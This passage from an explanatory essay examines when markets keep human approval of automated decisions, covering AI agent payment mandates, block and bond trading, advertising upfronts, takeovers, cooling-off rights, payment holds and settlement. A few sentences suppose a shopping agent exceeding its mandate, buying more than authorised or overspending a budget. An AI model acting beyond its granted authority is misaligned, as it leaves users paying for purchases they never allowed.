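The budget also works only if someone tracks the total spent. The documentation for Farigate, a product that checks mandates, shows that it records budget and recurrence limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them from one payment to the next. With such a system, a user who signed a $200 budget could still lose $600, though they would have strong proof that the agent exceeded its authority. Other companies build the cap into the payment service. Amazon Web Services, for example, has added budget and time controls to its tool for agent payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS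 Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

A budget limits the loss but doesn't make the spending worthwhile. Roberts describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the maker of a granola bar gives an agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign, and the agent buys images, music, a script and advertising. The maker can lose no more than $400, but the agent could spend all of it on advertisements that nobody looks at, as some large advertisers' software did with far bigger budgets.

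### When the shop wants to ask

A shop that isn't sure what an absent customer wants can require the customer to come back. In the concert example from AP2 version 0.1, the shop has three kinds of seats that fit the request. It can show the customer all three or sell the cheapest pair that qualifies. AP2 leaves this decision to the shop, on the assumption that it will weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. A shop with a strict no-refund policy would have little reason to ask the customer to choose.

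Banks and credential providers can also interrupt a purchase, for example with the one-time codes they already use against fraud. This resembles the bracket supplier's policy of reviewing only the riskiest quotes. The interruption does little harm if the shop holds the price until morning. But if 50 pairs of sneakers are selling out in four minutes, they will be gone before an absent buyer confirms.

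### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

Mandates give the parties to a dispute better evidence, but they don't determine who pays. Version 0.1 listed the evidence for several kinds of dispute and left each payment network to write its own liability rules. Version 0.2 leaves dispute handling out of the specification.

If the shopper approved a final order for sneakers in the wrong size, the signed checkout mandate is strong evidence that the mistake was the shopper's. If the mandate allowed one pair and the agent bought two, the records show the mismatch, and the shop also looks at fault because AP2 required it to check the quantity before accepting the order. If the shop never sent the sneakers, it will have a valid mandate and a payment but no proof of delivery.

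AP2's list doesn't include an order that stayed within every limit but that the shopper didn't want. The evidence in that case favors the shop, so the shopper would have to rely on the return policy, which allows 30 days in AP2's sample, or on a legal right to cancel. Mandates therefore protect shops from customers who falsely deny a purchase at least as well as they protect customers from their agents.

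Card companies also haven't settled who is responsible when an agent buys something outside its instructions. Mastercard told Fortune that agent purchases would have the same protections as other card purchases. When the magazine asked who would be responsible in such a case, Mastercard referred to the Verifiable Intent record and didn't name anyone.

### Can an absent person satisfy European rules?

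The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments that the payer starts. Payers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and for an online purchase the proof must apply to a specific amount and payee.

A shopper who is present can easily use a fingerprint to approve an exact amount and payee, such as $199 to a named shop. A shopper who signs a mandate on Monday evening for a later purchase can name the shop but knows only the maximum price. If the mandate lets the agent choose among five shops, the shopper knows neither the exact amount nor the payee when signing.

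The law firm Osborne Clarke advises that PSD2 and its authentication rules apply to agent payments as they do to others, but that what counts as valid authorization when a user delegates the decision is one open question. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the technology consultancy Reply, suggests that delegated purchases could use existing arrangements for payments that a merchant starts or for recurring payments of varying size. Reply expects liability to stay much the same if a person signs the final payment, but expects the industry to move towards sharing it if an agent acts alone.

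Sopra Steria's *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026) estimates that PSD2's successor will generally apply from the first half of 2028. The detailed standards on authentication are due a year after the law enters into force. Until then, a European bank that is unsure about an open mandate can ask the customer to approve the final payment, which makes the purchase human-present again.

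### How much buying happens without approval?

Programs already make millions of payments that nobody approves individually. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports, using figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis, that agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by September 2026. FintecDaily puts the total across all blockchains at over 165 million payments, worth more than $50 million. That amount is about a third of what the 66 companies in the ANA's audit spent on online advertising in one quarter.

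FintecDaily reports that 87% of these payments were for ten cents or less, and that the largest category was paying for the use of AI models. EconoTimes reports a separate count of 136.7 million payments on Base worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each, so a small share of larger payments must account for most of the money. The researchers who did that count cautioned that their categories don't show what the payers intended. Payment records alone also offer little evidence that the sellers delivered anything.

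The cost of a reviewer's time is enough to explain why people don't approve payments as small as two cents. At the $40 an hour assumed for the bracket supplier's reviewer, three seconds of attention costs 3.3 cents, so checking a two-cent payment would cost more than the payment itself, even if the seller were happy to wait a week.

For ordinary shopping, Meta's Muse, a popular personal agent, finds products and goes through the checkout but leaves the final approval to the user. In a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of American and British fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let agents search and compare products, and 37% would let them authorize payments. The 37% comes from a different group of people and a broader question than the 7%, and both surveys measured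 what people said they would do.

Merchants have also been slow to support payments by autonomous agents. Flagship Advisory Partners, a payments consultancy, reviewed 80 large American and European merchants around the start of 2026 and again in August, and found no increase in the number that had declared support. *AP2*, a guide from the software company Lumar, classed the use of AP2 as "early pilots" in July.

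Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts in October that personal agents such as Muse had brought agent shopping to "a bit of a turning point". If he is right, the surveys and merchant reviews may soon be out of date. But more shopping through Muse wouldn't by itself reduce human approval, because the user still approves the order. The change may also be hard to measure. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that only 23% of merchants can tell AI-driven traffic from human traffic, so most probably couldn't report how many of their orders came from agents, let alone how many of those a person had approved.

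## Why do people still negotiate deals in automated markets?

A pension fund can sell shares on an electronic exchange in a fraction of a second. If it has a million to sell, its trader may phone a broker instead and spend the afternoon looking for a buyer. People also negotiate many corporate bond trades, the yearly sale of American television advertising, and company takeovers. In all four cases, the parties have time to ask someone for approval because they have chosen counterparties who are willing to wait.

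### Why a large order moves the price

Suppose a stock trades at $20.00, and the exchange shows offers to buy 10,000 shares at $19.99 and another 10,000 at each cent below that. If a fund sells a million shares at once, it fills the offers at 100 prices, from $19.99 down to $19.00, and gets an average of about $19.50 a share.

The fund's software could instead sell 10,000 shares at a time throughout the day. If new buyers appear after each sale, every order gets $19.99. But other traders' software may detect the steady selling and predict more. Those traders then offer less or sell before the fund does. If this happens after the fund has sold 200,000 shares and the price falls by 20 cents, the remaining 800,000 sell at $19.79.

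A broker might find one buyer for the whole million at $19.90. But investors who turn the broker down now know about the sale. If one of them sells first and the price falls by 20 cents, the buyer may pay only $19.70.

| How the fund sells | Average price | Cost compared with $20.00 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once on the exchange | $19.495 | $505,000 |
| In 100 small orders, unnoticed | $19.99 | $10,000 |
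| In 100 small orders, noticed after 20 | $19.83 | $170,000 |
| Through a broker, in secret | $19.90 | $100,000 |
| Through a broker, with a leak | $19.70 | $300,000 |

Traders call this problem information leakage. In the example, if other traders are sure to notice the small orders, the broker is cheaper as long as the chance of a leak through the broker is below 35%. If the software can hide the sale, it is much cheaper than any broker. Fast traders can react to the fund's first orders before it has sent the rest, which can give a large seller a reason to use a slower market.

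### How a broker keeps a seller honest

The buyer of a million shares has to worry that the seller knows something bad about the company. *Does an Electronic Stock Exchange Need an Upstairs Market?* (Bessembinder and Venkataraman, 2002) describes how brokers in Paris dealt with this in the late 1990s. Brokers usually had long relationships with their clients. They told possible buyers the size of the order but not who was selling. A broker could also ask the client for a "no bagging" commitment, a promise not to trade again for a set period. This promise is no burden to a fund that needs cash and has disclosed its whole sale, but it gets in the way of one that expects bad news and plans to sell another million shares the next day.

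The client has a reason to keep the promise because the broker can refuse to deal with it again. Suppose a fund could gain $100,000 by breaking the promise. If the fund sells four blocks a year, and each sale costs it $100,000 with the broker but $170,000 without, losing the broker would cost it $280,000 a year. Buyers on an anonymous exchange can't punish a seller this way because they don't know who the seller is.

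### Do people get better prices, or different trades?

Bessembinder and Venkataraman compared negotiated and electronic trades using 92,170 blocks in 225 Paris stocks between April 1997 and March 1998. They set a minimum block size for each stock, averaging about $290,000. Brokers negotiated only a third of the blocks, but these made up almost 67% of the volume. Among the largest blocks, the negotiated share was 87%.

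Negotiated sales cost 0.59% of the order's value on average, compared with 0.74% for electronic ones. On a $20 million sale, that is about $119,000 against $147,000. The gap was wider for purchases, at 0.66% against 1.19%. In a later abstract of the study, Venkataraman and Bessembinder (2003) report that negotiated blocks cost only 20% as much as trading immediately against displayed orders, or 35% if hidden orders are included. That comparison overstates the brokers' advantage, because a fund can also split its order over a day. The data record trades rather than the orders behind them, so an order sold in many small pieces wouldn't appear as a block.

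Brokers also got the larger orders and more of those in thinly traded stocks, which are harder to fill. But the share price ended up only 0.11% lower after a negotiated sale, compared with 0.57% lower after an electronic one. This suggests that the brokers' sellers knew bad news less often, which should have made their orders easier to fill.

The rest of the cost is what the seller pays the other side for taking the shares. This was 0.48% in negotiated trades and 0.17% in automated ones. After adjusting for how traders chose between the two markets, Bessembinder and Venkataraman estimated that using a broker would add 0.41 percentage points to this cost for a typical sale and 0.64 points for a typical purchase. Brokers were therefore worth using for clients who could convince them that they had no private information, but using them for every block would have been a costly mistake.

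Markets Media's *High-Touch Equity Trading Declines* reports that the share of American institutions' stock trading that went through human brokers fell from 56% in 2012 to 44% in the year to early 2021. Blocks traded during the day make up only about 6% of all US share volume. Two monthly reports from the brokerage Rosenblatt give figures of 5.70% and 6.22%. Each was slightly lower than the previous month's figure, but two monthly changes are too few to establish a trend.

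Many of those blocks no longer need a negotiator. BIDS, an electronic venue, matches large buyers and sellers without revealing who they are. Cboe's *BIDS Trading* (2026) reports an average block of 22,404 shares on the venue, so the fund in the example would need about 45 of them. Leakage is a good reason to avoid an exchange that shows everyone's orders, but software can also prevent it.

### Corporate bonds are leaving the phone

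One company may have dozens of bonds outstanding, each with its own interest rate and repayment date, and most of them rarely trade. *The need to negotiate a consensus price* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the last reported price is therefore often too old to rely on, so buyers and sellers have to agree on a new one. They traditionally did this by phone, with one dealer at a time.

On an electronic platform, an investor can ask many dealers for quotes at once and set a deadline. The investor sees the quotes when time runs out and takes the best one, or none. *Click or Call?* (Hendershott and Madhavan, 2012) compared this method with trading by phone, using all 1.8 million US trades in investment-grade corporate bonds (those with the safer credit ratings) from January 2010 to April 2011. Trades between $100,000 and $1 million cost about 0.09% on the platform MarketAxess and about 0.32% by phone,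 or roughly $430 against $1,620 on a $500,000 trade. Yet MarketAxess handled only 26% of trades that size, and 3.6% of those of $5 million or more.

Hendershott and Madhavan explain the choice between phone and electronic platform as a trade-off between the effort of contacting dealers and the risk of revealing the investor's plans. An electronic request to 25 dealers saves 25 phone calls but tells 25 firms what the investor wants to do. For the largest trades, the platform's price advantage disappeared after Hendershott and Madhavan adjusted for the age, maturity and size of the bond issue. When they also modeled how investors chose between phone and platform, the platform was about 0.04 percentage points cheaper for an average bond, even for the largest trades. The phone was cheaper only for bonds from issues less than a third of the average size. Neither calculation includes the hours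 spent on the phone or the roughly 30% of electronic requests that ended without a trade.

Their estimates suggested that more of the big trades could move to electronic trading, and many have. Treasury & Risk's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports Barclays's estimate that about 35% of investment-grade trades of $5 million or more were electronic at the end of 2025, up from 7% just under a decade earlier. People handled the rest. At the same average pace, the electronic share would pass half around 2030, and Barclays thinks it could reach 60%.

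Electronic trading grew from about 20% of investment-grade bond volume in 2015 to about 50% in 2025, counting trades of all sizes, according to figures cited in *The Evolution of the Corporate Bond Market* (Kargar, Lester and colleagues, 2026). *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (The DESK, 2026) puts the share at 53% for June 2026, and at 34% for high-yield bonds, which are riskier. The share has grown in steps, with several flat years between them, so a pause in growth is weak evidence that people must handle the remaining trades.

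Portfolio trading shows how software can come to handle a task that was once too complex for it. An investor offers a dealer a whole basket of bonds and gets one price for all of them, so the hard-to-sell bonds are sold with the easy ones. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring Global Investments, told Bloomberg that a $600 million basket took him less than an hour in March 2026. A few years earlier, it would have taken days of calls to several dealers. By June, such baskets made up 13.8% of US corporate bond volume.

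Speed explains little of this change. When an investor sets a deadline, dealers gain nothing by answering first, and Barnes (2026) notes in *Roundtable debate* that trading quickly matters less in bonds than in shares. Cost and volume are better explanations. The research firm Coalition Greenwich (2026) found that corporate bond trading grew 22% in 2025, while investors' trading desks added only a few staff. Among dealers, Morgan Stanley's software can now execute trades of up to $12 million. JPMorgan's head of quantitative trading compared the bank's traders to pilots monitoring a highly automated aircraft, which puts them on the loop, supervising trades rather than approving each one.

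Electronic trading figures overstate how much negotiation has disappeared, because some traders agree a price by phone or chat and then enter the trade on a platform to simplify the paperwork. Hendershott and Madhavan also cite research showing that US government bonds trade mostly by computer while they are the newest issue, but that more of the business returns to human brokers when a newer issue replaces them and fewer people want to trade them.

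### Negotiated once, automated afterwards

American television companies sell much of a season's advertising in advance, in yearly negotiations called the upfront. An advertiser may want time during a particular final, no rival's ad in the same break, and the right to cancel part of the order. The buyer has to explain terms like these, and the seller has to decide what they are worth. Settling early also benefits both sides, since the advertiser secures scarce airtime and the network knows some of its income.

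The upfront is growing, although traditional television's share of it is shrinking. MediaPost's *Prime-Time Upfront +5% To $31B, CPMs Drop* reports an estimated $31 billion of sales for the 2025–26 season. Streaming sales rose 17.9%, while broadcast networks fell 2.5% and cable fell 4.3%. For 2026, EMARKETER's *Digital Video Forecast and Trends Q2 2026* (2026) projected that advertisers would commit $17.73 billion to internet-connected television and $16.98 billion to traditional prime time, which would give streaming 51% of the total. Netflix (2026) said that its upfront commitments had nearly doubled.

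Software increasingly carries out deals that people have negotiated. Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* describes sellers letting advertisers count automated purchases towards their upfront commitments. Another edition of the briefing reports that advertisers with upfront deals now account for nearly half of the demand in Warner Bros. Discovery's automated auctions. People negotiate the upfront deal once a year and don't have to approve each showing of an ad. Careful online advertisers do something similar when they approve a list of sellers and let software bid for the impressions.

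### Selling a whole company

Anyone can buy a few shares of a listed company in milliseconds, but takeovers have no automated market. Even companies that run electronic markets arrange takeovers by agreement. In July 2026, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to acquire MarketAxess, another electronic market operator, as Royal (2026) reports in *Intercontinental Exchange agrees to acquire MarketAxess Holdings*.

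People do most of the bidding for a company before the deal is announced, according to *Unravelling Bidding Strategies in M&A Transactions* (2024). During this period, possible buyers sign confidentiality agreements to see the company's private information. Boone and Mulherin's *How Are Firms Sold?* (2007) found that half of the companies in its sample of 1990s takeovers had held a private auction among several bidders, while the other half had negotiated with just one. Most deals combine auctions and negotiation, according to *Negotiauctions*, so the line between the two is often blurred.

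Shareholders of the target companies gained about as much from negotiated sales as from auctions. The number of bidders may still matter, because the companies did not choose their method at random. A company with an obvious buyer may do best to negotiate, while one without may need an auction. The risk of leaks matters too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Pre-Public M&A Negotiations* (2020) reports that when more bidders take part early on, news of the takeover is more likely to affect the target's share price before the announcement.

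A bidder would gain little from making a faster offer, because it needs time to read the target's contracts, the target's board has to decide whether to recommend the price, and large mergers often face a legal waiting period. In terms of the break-even condition, review costs almost nothing compared with the loss from a bad takeover, and it rarely causes the bidder to lose the deal.

### Which reasons would outlast capable AI agents?

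The difficulty of finding a buyer is probably the weakest protection for human negotiators. An AI agent could contact a hundred investors in the time a broker takes to call one, but this would reveal the sale to all of them. The agent would need to learn whom not to contact, as brokers do from experience, but it could learn this from records. MarketAxess is already testing a score for how reliably dealers honor the interest they advertise. Such a score could also help software penalize firms for bad faith, as long as it can identify the firm it is dealing with.

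Complexity doesn't look like a much safer reason for people to keep negotiating. Shaun Copeman, a bond trader at Federated Hermes, told Barnes's roundtable that a conversation about one bond may turn to related bonds if the first is hard to find, and that this isn't easy to do electronically. The difficulty arises with a form that accepts only one bond. An AI agent that can hold a conversation should have less trouble, especially as younger traders already prefer chat to the phone. People once thought that the baskets Clegg now sells in under an hour would never go electronic. Dan Dewar of Invesco, another participant in the roundtable, made the same prediction about "whole swathes of this market".

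Responsibility is a stronger reason because it doesn't depend on the limits of software. When a board accepts a takeover offer, shareholders want to know who decided and why, and they can replace or sue the directors but not an AI agent. But this only justifies keeping human approval, since a board could let agents negotiate every clause and still have a person approve the deal before signing. In Dewar's account of a difficult bond sale, the trader similarly asks the fund manager whether to sell now or wait.

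People may also prefer to deal with people they know. In a survey by Coalition Greenwich (2023), about 80% of bond traders working for investors said maintaining relationships with dealers played a big role in how and where they traded. *Quote Competition in Corporate Bonds* (Hendershott, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the dealer advertising the best price often didn't get the order. Loyalty could explain that, but so could doubts about whether the dealer would honor the price, since advertised quotes aren't binding.

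Capable AI agents would not remove this preference, but a fund that is happy to wait for a phone call, and to pay a little more for it, still needs a dealer that employs people to trade by phone. Adam Jones, who used to run electronic trading at the bank RBC, told Bloomberg that the voice business was "really fading away" while the teams building algorithms grew. If enough other clients switch to electronic trading, dealers may close their voice desks, and the fund would lose its human counterparty even though it was never too slow.

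## Where do laws and market rules protect delay?

A fund can trade by phone only as long as dealers keep answering. A law or market rule can protect slow decisions more firmly because it can make everyone wait.

When a buyer's agent favors early quotes, three equally good bracket suppliers each earn $2 more per quote if they all keep review, but any one of them gains by dropping it alone. If the marketplace ignores all quotes until noon, a supplier that skips review no longer gets its quote considered first, so it wins no extra orders and loses the $2.

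The noon rule makes review affordable but doesn't guarantee it. If managers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, a supplier would earn about $5.57 a quote with review and $6.67 without, so all three suppliers would wait until noon without reviewing their quotes.

Existing rules differ in how long they last and in who can stop the deal in the meantime.

| Rule | Length of delay | Who can stop the deal |
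|---|---|---|
| US Cooling-Off Rule | Until midnight of the third business day after the sale | The buyer, for any reason |
| EU right of withdrawal | 14 days, counted from delivery for most goods | The buyer, for any reason |
| US merger waiting period | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer | Officials, by going to court |
| UK hold on suspicious payments | Up to four business days | The payer or the bank |
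| US share settlement | One business day | Neither side alone |

### Buying first and reconsidering later

The US Cooling-Off Rule mainly covers sales made in people's homes. According to an FTC leaflet (2019), it applies to purchases of $25 or more at home and $130 or more at temporary locations such as a hotel room or fairground. It doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by mail or by phone, so it excludes nearly everything an AI agent would buy.

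European shoppers have a broader right. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, as Crowell & Moring's *From Checkout To Opt-Out* (2026) explains. Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal button. ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) says that the website or app that took the order must make it easy to cancel. Exceptions include perishable goods, made-to-order goods and tickets for events on a fixed date.

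These rights don't slow the buyer down. A shopper can accept an offer in a second, secure the price, and think about it afterwards, while the seller waits to learn whether the sale will stand. No seller covered by the rule can gain an advantage by refusing to offer these rights. But only consumers have them, so a manufacturer whose software orders the wrong brackets can't use them.

### How often do buyers change their minds?

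Buyers seem to cancel very rarely during cooling-off periods. Research assistants called 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014). Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. About 35% of these said buyers never canceled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. These were the businesses' own estimates, and those that agreed to talk may not be typical.

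A low cancellation rate could just mean that customers are happy. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers in which none of those with a right to cancel had used it, but 78% were very satisfied with what they had bought. About 82% said their purchase arrived after the three-day cancellation period had ended, so they had to decide before seeing it. The EU's 14-day period avoids this problem for goods because it starts at delivery.

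Some buyers don't know they have the right to cancel, or don't feel able to use it. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the businesses that gave only written notice said nobody ever canceled, compared with 27% of those that also told customers in person. Sovern doubts that so few cancellations do much to deter high-pressure selling. But more than four fifths of the businesses that answered a question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing, so it can be worth having even if it helps few people.

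Whether a sale stands by default may matter more than how many days the buyer has to cancel. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports a Deakin University survey of 759 people about cooling-off rights and an opt-in alternative, in which a sale goes ahead only if the buyer confirms it later. The researchers concluded that cooling-off periods don't overcome people's tendency to stick with something they have already agreed to or own. An opt-in rule would put the buyer back in the loop, whereas a cooling-off right puts the buyer on the loop, since the purchase stands unless the buyer acts.

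People also have less need for a cooling-off period after signing if they had plenty of time beforehand. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* reports that Australian consumers rarely used their cooling-off rights in industries where the sales process before signing was already long.

### What handgun waiting periods show

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before they can collect the gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared changes in gun deaths between states that did and didn't change their waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They estimated that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by 17%.

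States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in ways that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998, and again found a 17% reduction in gun homicides. Homicides without guns did not change significantly. The act also introduced background checks, which makes the effect of the wait harder to separate, though the study adjusted for this.

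Later work has found much less effect on homicide. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of ten kinds of state law together, using deaths from 1979 to 2019. Its central estimate was that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 1%, with a 95% range from a 13% reduction to a 14% increase. A study by Griffin Edwards and others, described in UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*, found that delays prevented suicides but not homicides.

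The evidence on suicide is more consistent, though not uniformly strong. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that adopting a waiting period reduced gun suicides by 12%, with larger reductions for longer waits. But after states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% while suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. A gun law should mainly affect gun deaths, so something else was probably changing in those states too.

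A compulsory delay is also weaker if people can easily go somewhere that doesn't have it. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarizes a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, which found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. The noon rule would have the same weakness if it covered only one marketplace, because a buyer in a hurry could order brackets through another.

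A handgun waiting period can work even if nobody reviews the purchase, because the buyer's anger or despair may pass. Purchasing software has no such emotions, so delaying an automated business deal helps only if someone uses the time to check the decision or if new information arrives.

### Time for officials to read

Merger law sets a waiting period and has officials review the merger during it. In the United States, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then wait while officials read the filing and talk to customers and competitors. If officials ask for more documents, the companies must supply them and then usually wait another 30 days. Officials can end the wait early if they see no problem.

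Congress created this system in 1976 because undoing a completed merger is difficult. The Justice Department challenged El Paso Natural Gas's takeover of another pipeline company in 1957, and separating them took until 1974. Companies also can't avoid the wait by combining operations early. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million to settle claims that the buyers had taken control of parts of the target's business too soon.

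Rival bidders face the same law, so none of them can win by skipping the wait. But some must wait longer than others. A competitor of the target may need a year to satisfy officials, while an investment fund with no similar business may need only the first 30 days. The target's board might reasonably accept a slightly lower price from the fund to close the deal sooner.

### Holding a suspicious payment

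British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, according to DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and can delay the payment only for as long as it needs to question the customer or someone else relevant.

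The regulations target fraud in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The victim has usually approved the payment already, perhaps with a fingerprint, so another approval screen may not help, but a phone call from the bank might. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports that the minister responsible hoped the extra time would "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent".

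This law allows delay but, unlike the noon rule, doesn't require it. A bank that holds too many genuine payments could lose customers to one that holds fewer. But banks also have a reason to use the power. According to guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, the change supports a requirement, in force since 7 October 2024, to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud. A British bank may therefore have to pay for a fraud it fails to stop, whereas Cigna bore hardly any of the loss when its doctors wrongly denied a claim.

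Suppose a bank could hold payments of £5,000 while it calls the customers. A call would persuade 40% of fraud victims to stop, and delaying a genuine payment does £100 of harm. Holding the payments is worthwhile if more than one in 21 is fraudulent. If a call persuaded only 10% of victims, the threshold would rise to one in six.

It is hard to tell how well the holds have worked. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's independent reviewer, rated the plan for monitoring and evaluating them as weak in *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). National fraud losses can't isolate their effect, because the reimbursement requirement began only 23 days before the holds did and also gave banks a reason to prevent fraud in other ways. A useful evaluation would count how many held payments were fraudulent and how many victims insisted on paying anyway. Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour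 Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024) reported that payment firms feared unintended consequences.

### Why regulators have also removed delay

In finance, regulators have recently done more to shorten delay than to protect it. When investors trade shares, the deal is binding at once, but the shares and money change hands later, at settlement. In the United States, this gap fell from two business days to one on 28 May 2024. The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan the same change for 11 October 2027.

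A shorter gap between trade and settlement reduces the damage if one side goes bankrupt before paying. A broker that buys $10 million of shares every day has about $20 million of unsettled purchases at any time under two-day settlement, and about $10 million under one-day settlement. Prices also have less time to move. The clearing house, which guarantees trades between buyers and sellers, can therefore ask for smaller deposits. After the United States moved to one-day settlement, the deposits it required fell by about $3 billion, or nearly a quarter. Brokers could use that money elsewhere or borrow less.

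Staff can use the time between a trade and its settlement to fix mistakes, though neither side can back out. They check that both sides recorded the same price and quantity, allocate the shares to the right funds, and arrange any foreign currency. After the US stock market closes at 4 p.m. in New York, investment managers have until 9 p.m. to confirm the details for normal processing. They previously had until 11:30 the next morning, or nineteen and a half hours instead of five. The new deadline is 2 a.m. in London, so a European manager needs software or night staff to meet it.

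Losing this time did not obviously increase errors. The share of trades that failed to settle on time stayed around 2%. Much of the work was matching records, which software does well, so the old delay had probably allowed slow processes to continue while preventing few mistakes.

The change does show one way a fast market can put pressure on a slower one. A fund that sells French shares on Monday to buy American ones has to pay on Tuesday but doesn't receive its money until Wednesday, so it has to borrow for a day. That mismatch is one reason for Europe's move. This pressure resembles the fourth step of the argument about human approval, except that whole markets are following one another, and each can change on a single date, so no broker has to give up its extra day before its local rivals do.

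### Ten seconds to pay

EU rules require instant euro bank transfers to arrive within ten seconds, at any time of day. Banks in the euro area have had to be able to receive them since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. They can't charge more for them than for ordinary transfers.

Faster payment saves businesses money. A company that receives €100,000 a day and gets it one day sooner needs to borrow €100,000 less. At 5% interest, that saves €5,000 a year. A small supplier can also ship goods as soon as the money arrives, without trusting an unfamiliar customer.

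The ten seconds start after the payer submits the payment, so a person can still take hours to decide whether to send it. Once sent, an ordinary transfer might wait at the bank long enough for the payer to call and stop it. Ten seconds is too short for that, or for bank staff to investigate a suspicious payment.

The EU replaced some of this checking with a step before approval. The payer's bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if they don't match. The check takes a few seconds and is free for the payer. It should catch many mistyped account numbers and fake invoices that use a real supplier's name. It is much less useful if a criminal has persuaded the victim to pay a named person, because the name will match. Payers can also ignore the warning, and may learn to after seeing many harmless ones.

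Checks against sanctions lists also had to change. Banks often screened each transfer, and staff had to review possible matches, many of which were people with similar names. For instant payments, banks now check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day. Staff can investigate a match without holding up a payment. The rule sped up the transaction by moving human judgment out of it, much as advertisers do when they approve sellers instead of individual impressions.

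### Can you cancel what your agent bought?

A right to cancel could let shoppers use fast agents and still decide whether to keep what they buy. If an agent for a shopper in Paris buys limited-edition sneakers at 3 a.m., the shopper can inspect them on arrival and return them within 14 days. An American shopper making the same purchase through an agent has no right to cancel under the Cooling-Off Rule and depends on the shop's return policy.

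Regulators have said more about how businesses should use agents than about what happens when a consumer's agent makes a purchase. *Agentic AI and consumers*, research published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in March 2026, says that consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. The CMA's guidance from the same month, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that the same rules apply to their AI agents as to their human staff. A shop's AI refund agent therefore has to respect customers' cancellation rights.

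The research doesn't explain how those rights work if the customer wasn't there for the purchase. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes that the CMA also leaves aside whether an AI agent is legally an "agent", though it doesn't question whether contracts an AI agent makes for a consumer are valid. If the contract is valid and the shopper is the customer, the shopper should have the usual right to cancel, because a right to cancel without a reason doesn't seem to depend on who placed the order.

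Some exceptions are harder to apply. Under EU law, a customer can lose the right to cancel a download by agreeing that it should start at once and acknowledging that this ends the right to cancel. If an agent ticks the consent box, it isn't clear that the shopper has agreed to anything. The 14-day cancellation period for a service starts when the parties make the contract, so a shopper who doesn't read the agent's messages could miss the whole period. With physical goods such as shoes, the delivery would at least alert the shopper to the purchase.

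Agents could also make cancellation much more common. An agent could order the same coat from five shops, keep the best and use the withdrawal button to cancel the other four orders, without the reluctance that seems to stop people from canceling. Shops have to refund the price and standard delivery, though they can usually make the customer pay to return the coat. If many shoppers' agents did this, shops would probably raise their prices or ask lawmakers to narrow the right to cancel.

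The CMA suggests that an agent should get confirmation before taking high-risk actions, and describes an example service that alerts users before irreversible decisions. A legal right to return the sneakers makes buying them less risky, so an agent might reasonably buy them without asking. Buyers normally have no such right with a ticket for a concert on a fixed date, so the agent would have a much better reason to wake the shopper first, even though tickets are the kind of purchase most likely to be lost in a few minutes' delay.

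## Can checking afterwards replace approval beforehand?

A shopper whose agent buys sneakers overnight can inspect them on delivery and send them back. A firm can supervise its software similarly by letting it act at once and having people check its work later. This puts people on the loop, and the firm loses no orders to delay because nobody waits for the check. But mistakes take effect before anyone sees them, so the check helps only if the firm can still undo them or stop them from recurring.

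### What a later check requires

Suppose the bracket supplier's software sends every quote immediately, and the manager reads the accepted orders each evening. The manager still catches 60% of errors and costs $2 per item read. If the supplier can cancel a mistaken order the next morning by paying the buyer $100, it earns about $8.64 a quote, compared with $6.00 without review. It also earns more than the $7.60 it would earn with prior approval and patient buyers, because the manager no longer reads quotes that buyers don't accept. If the supplier can't cancel, reading an order saves nothing on that order, and the supplier earns only $5.40 a quote.

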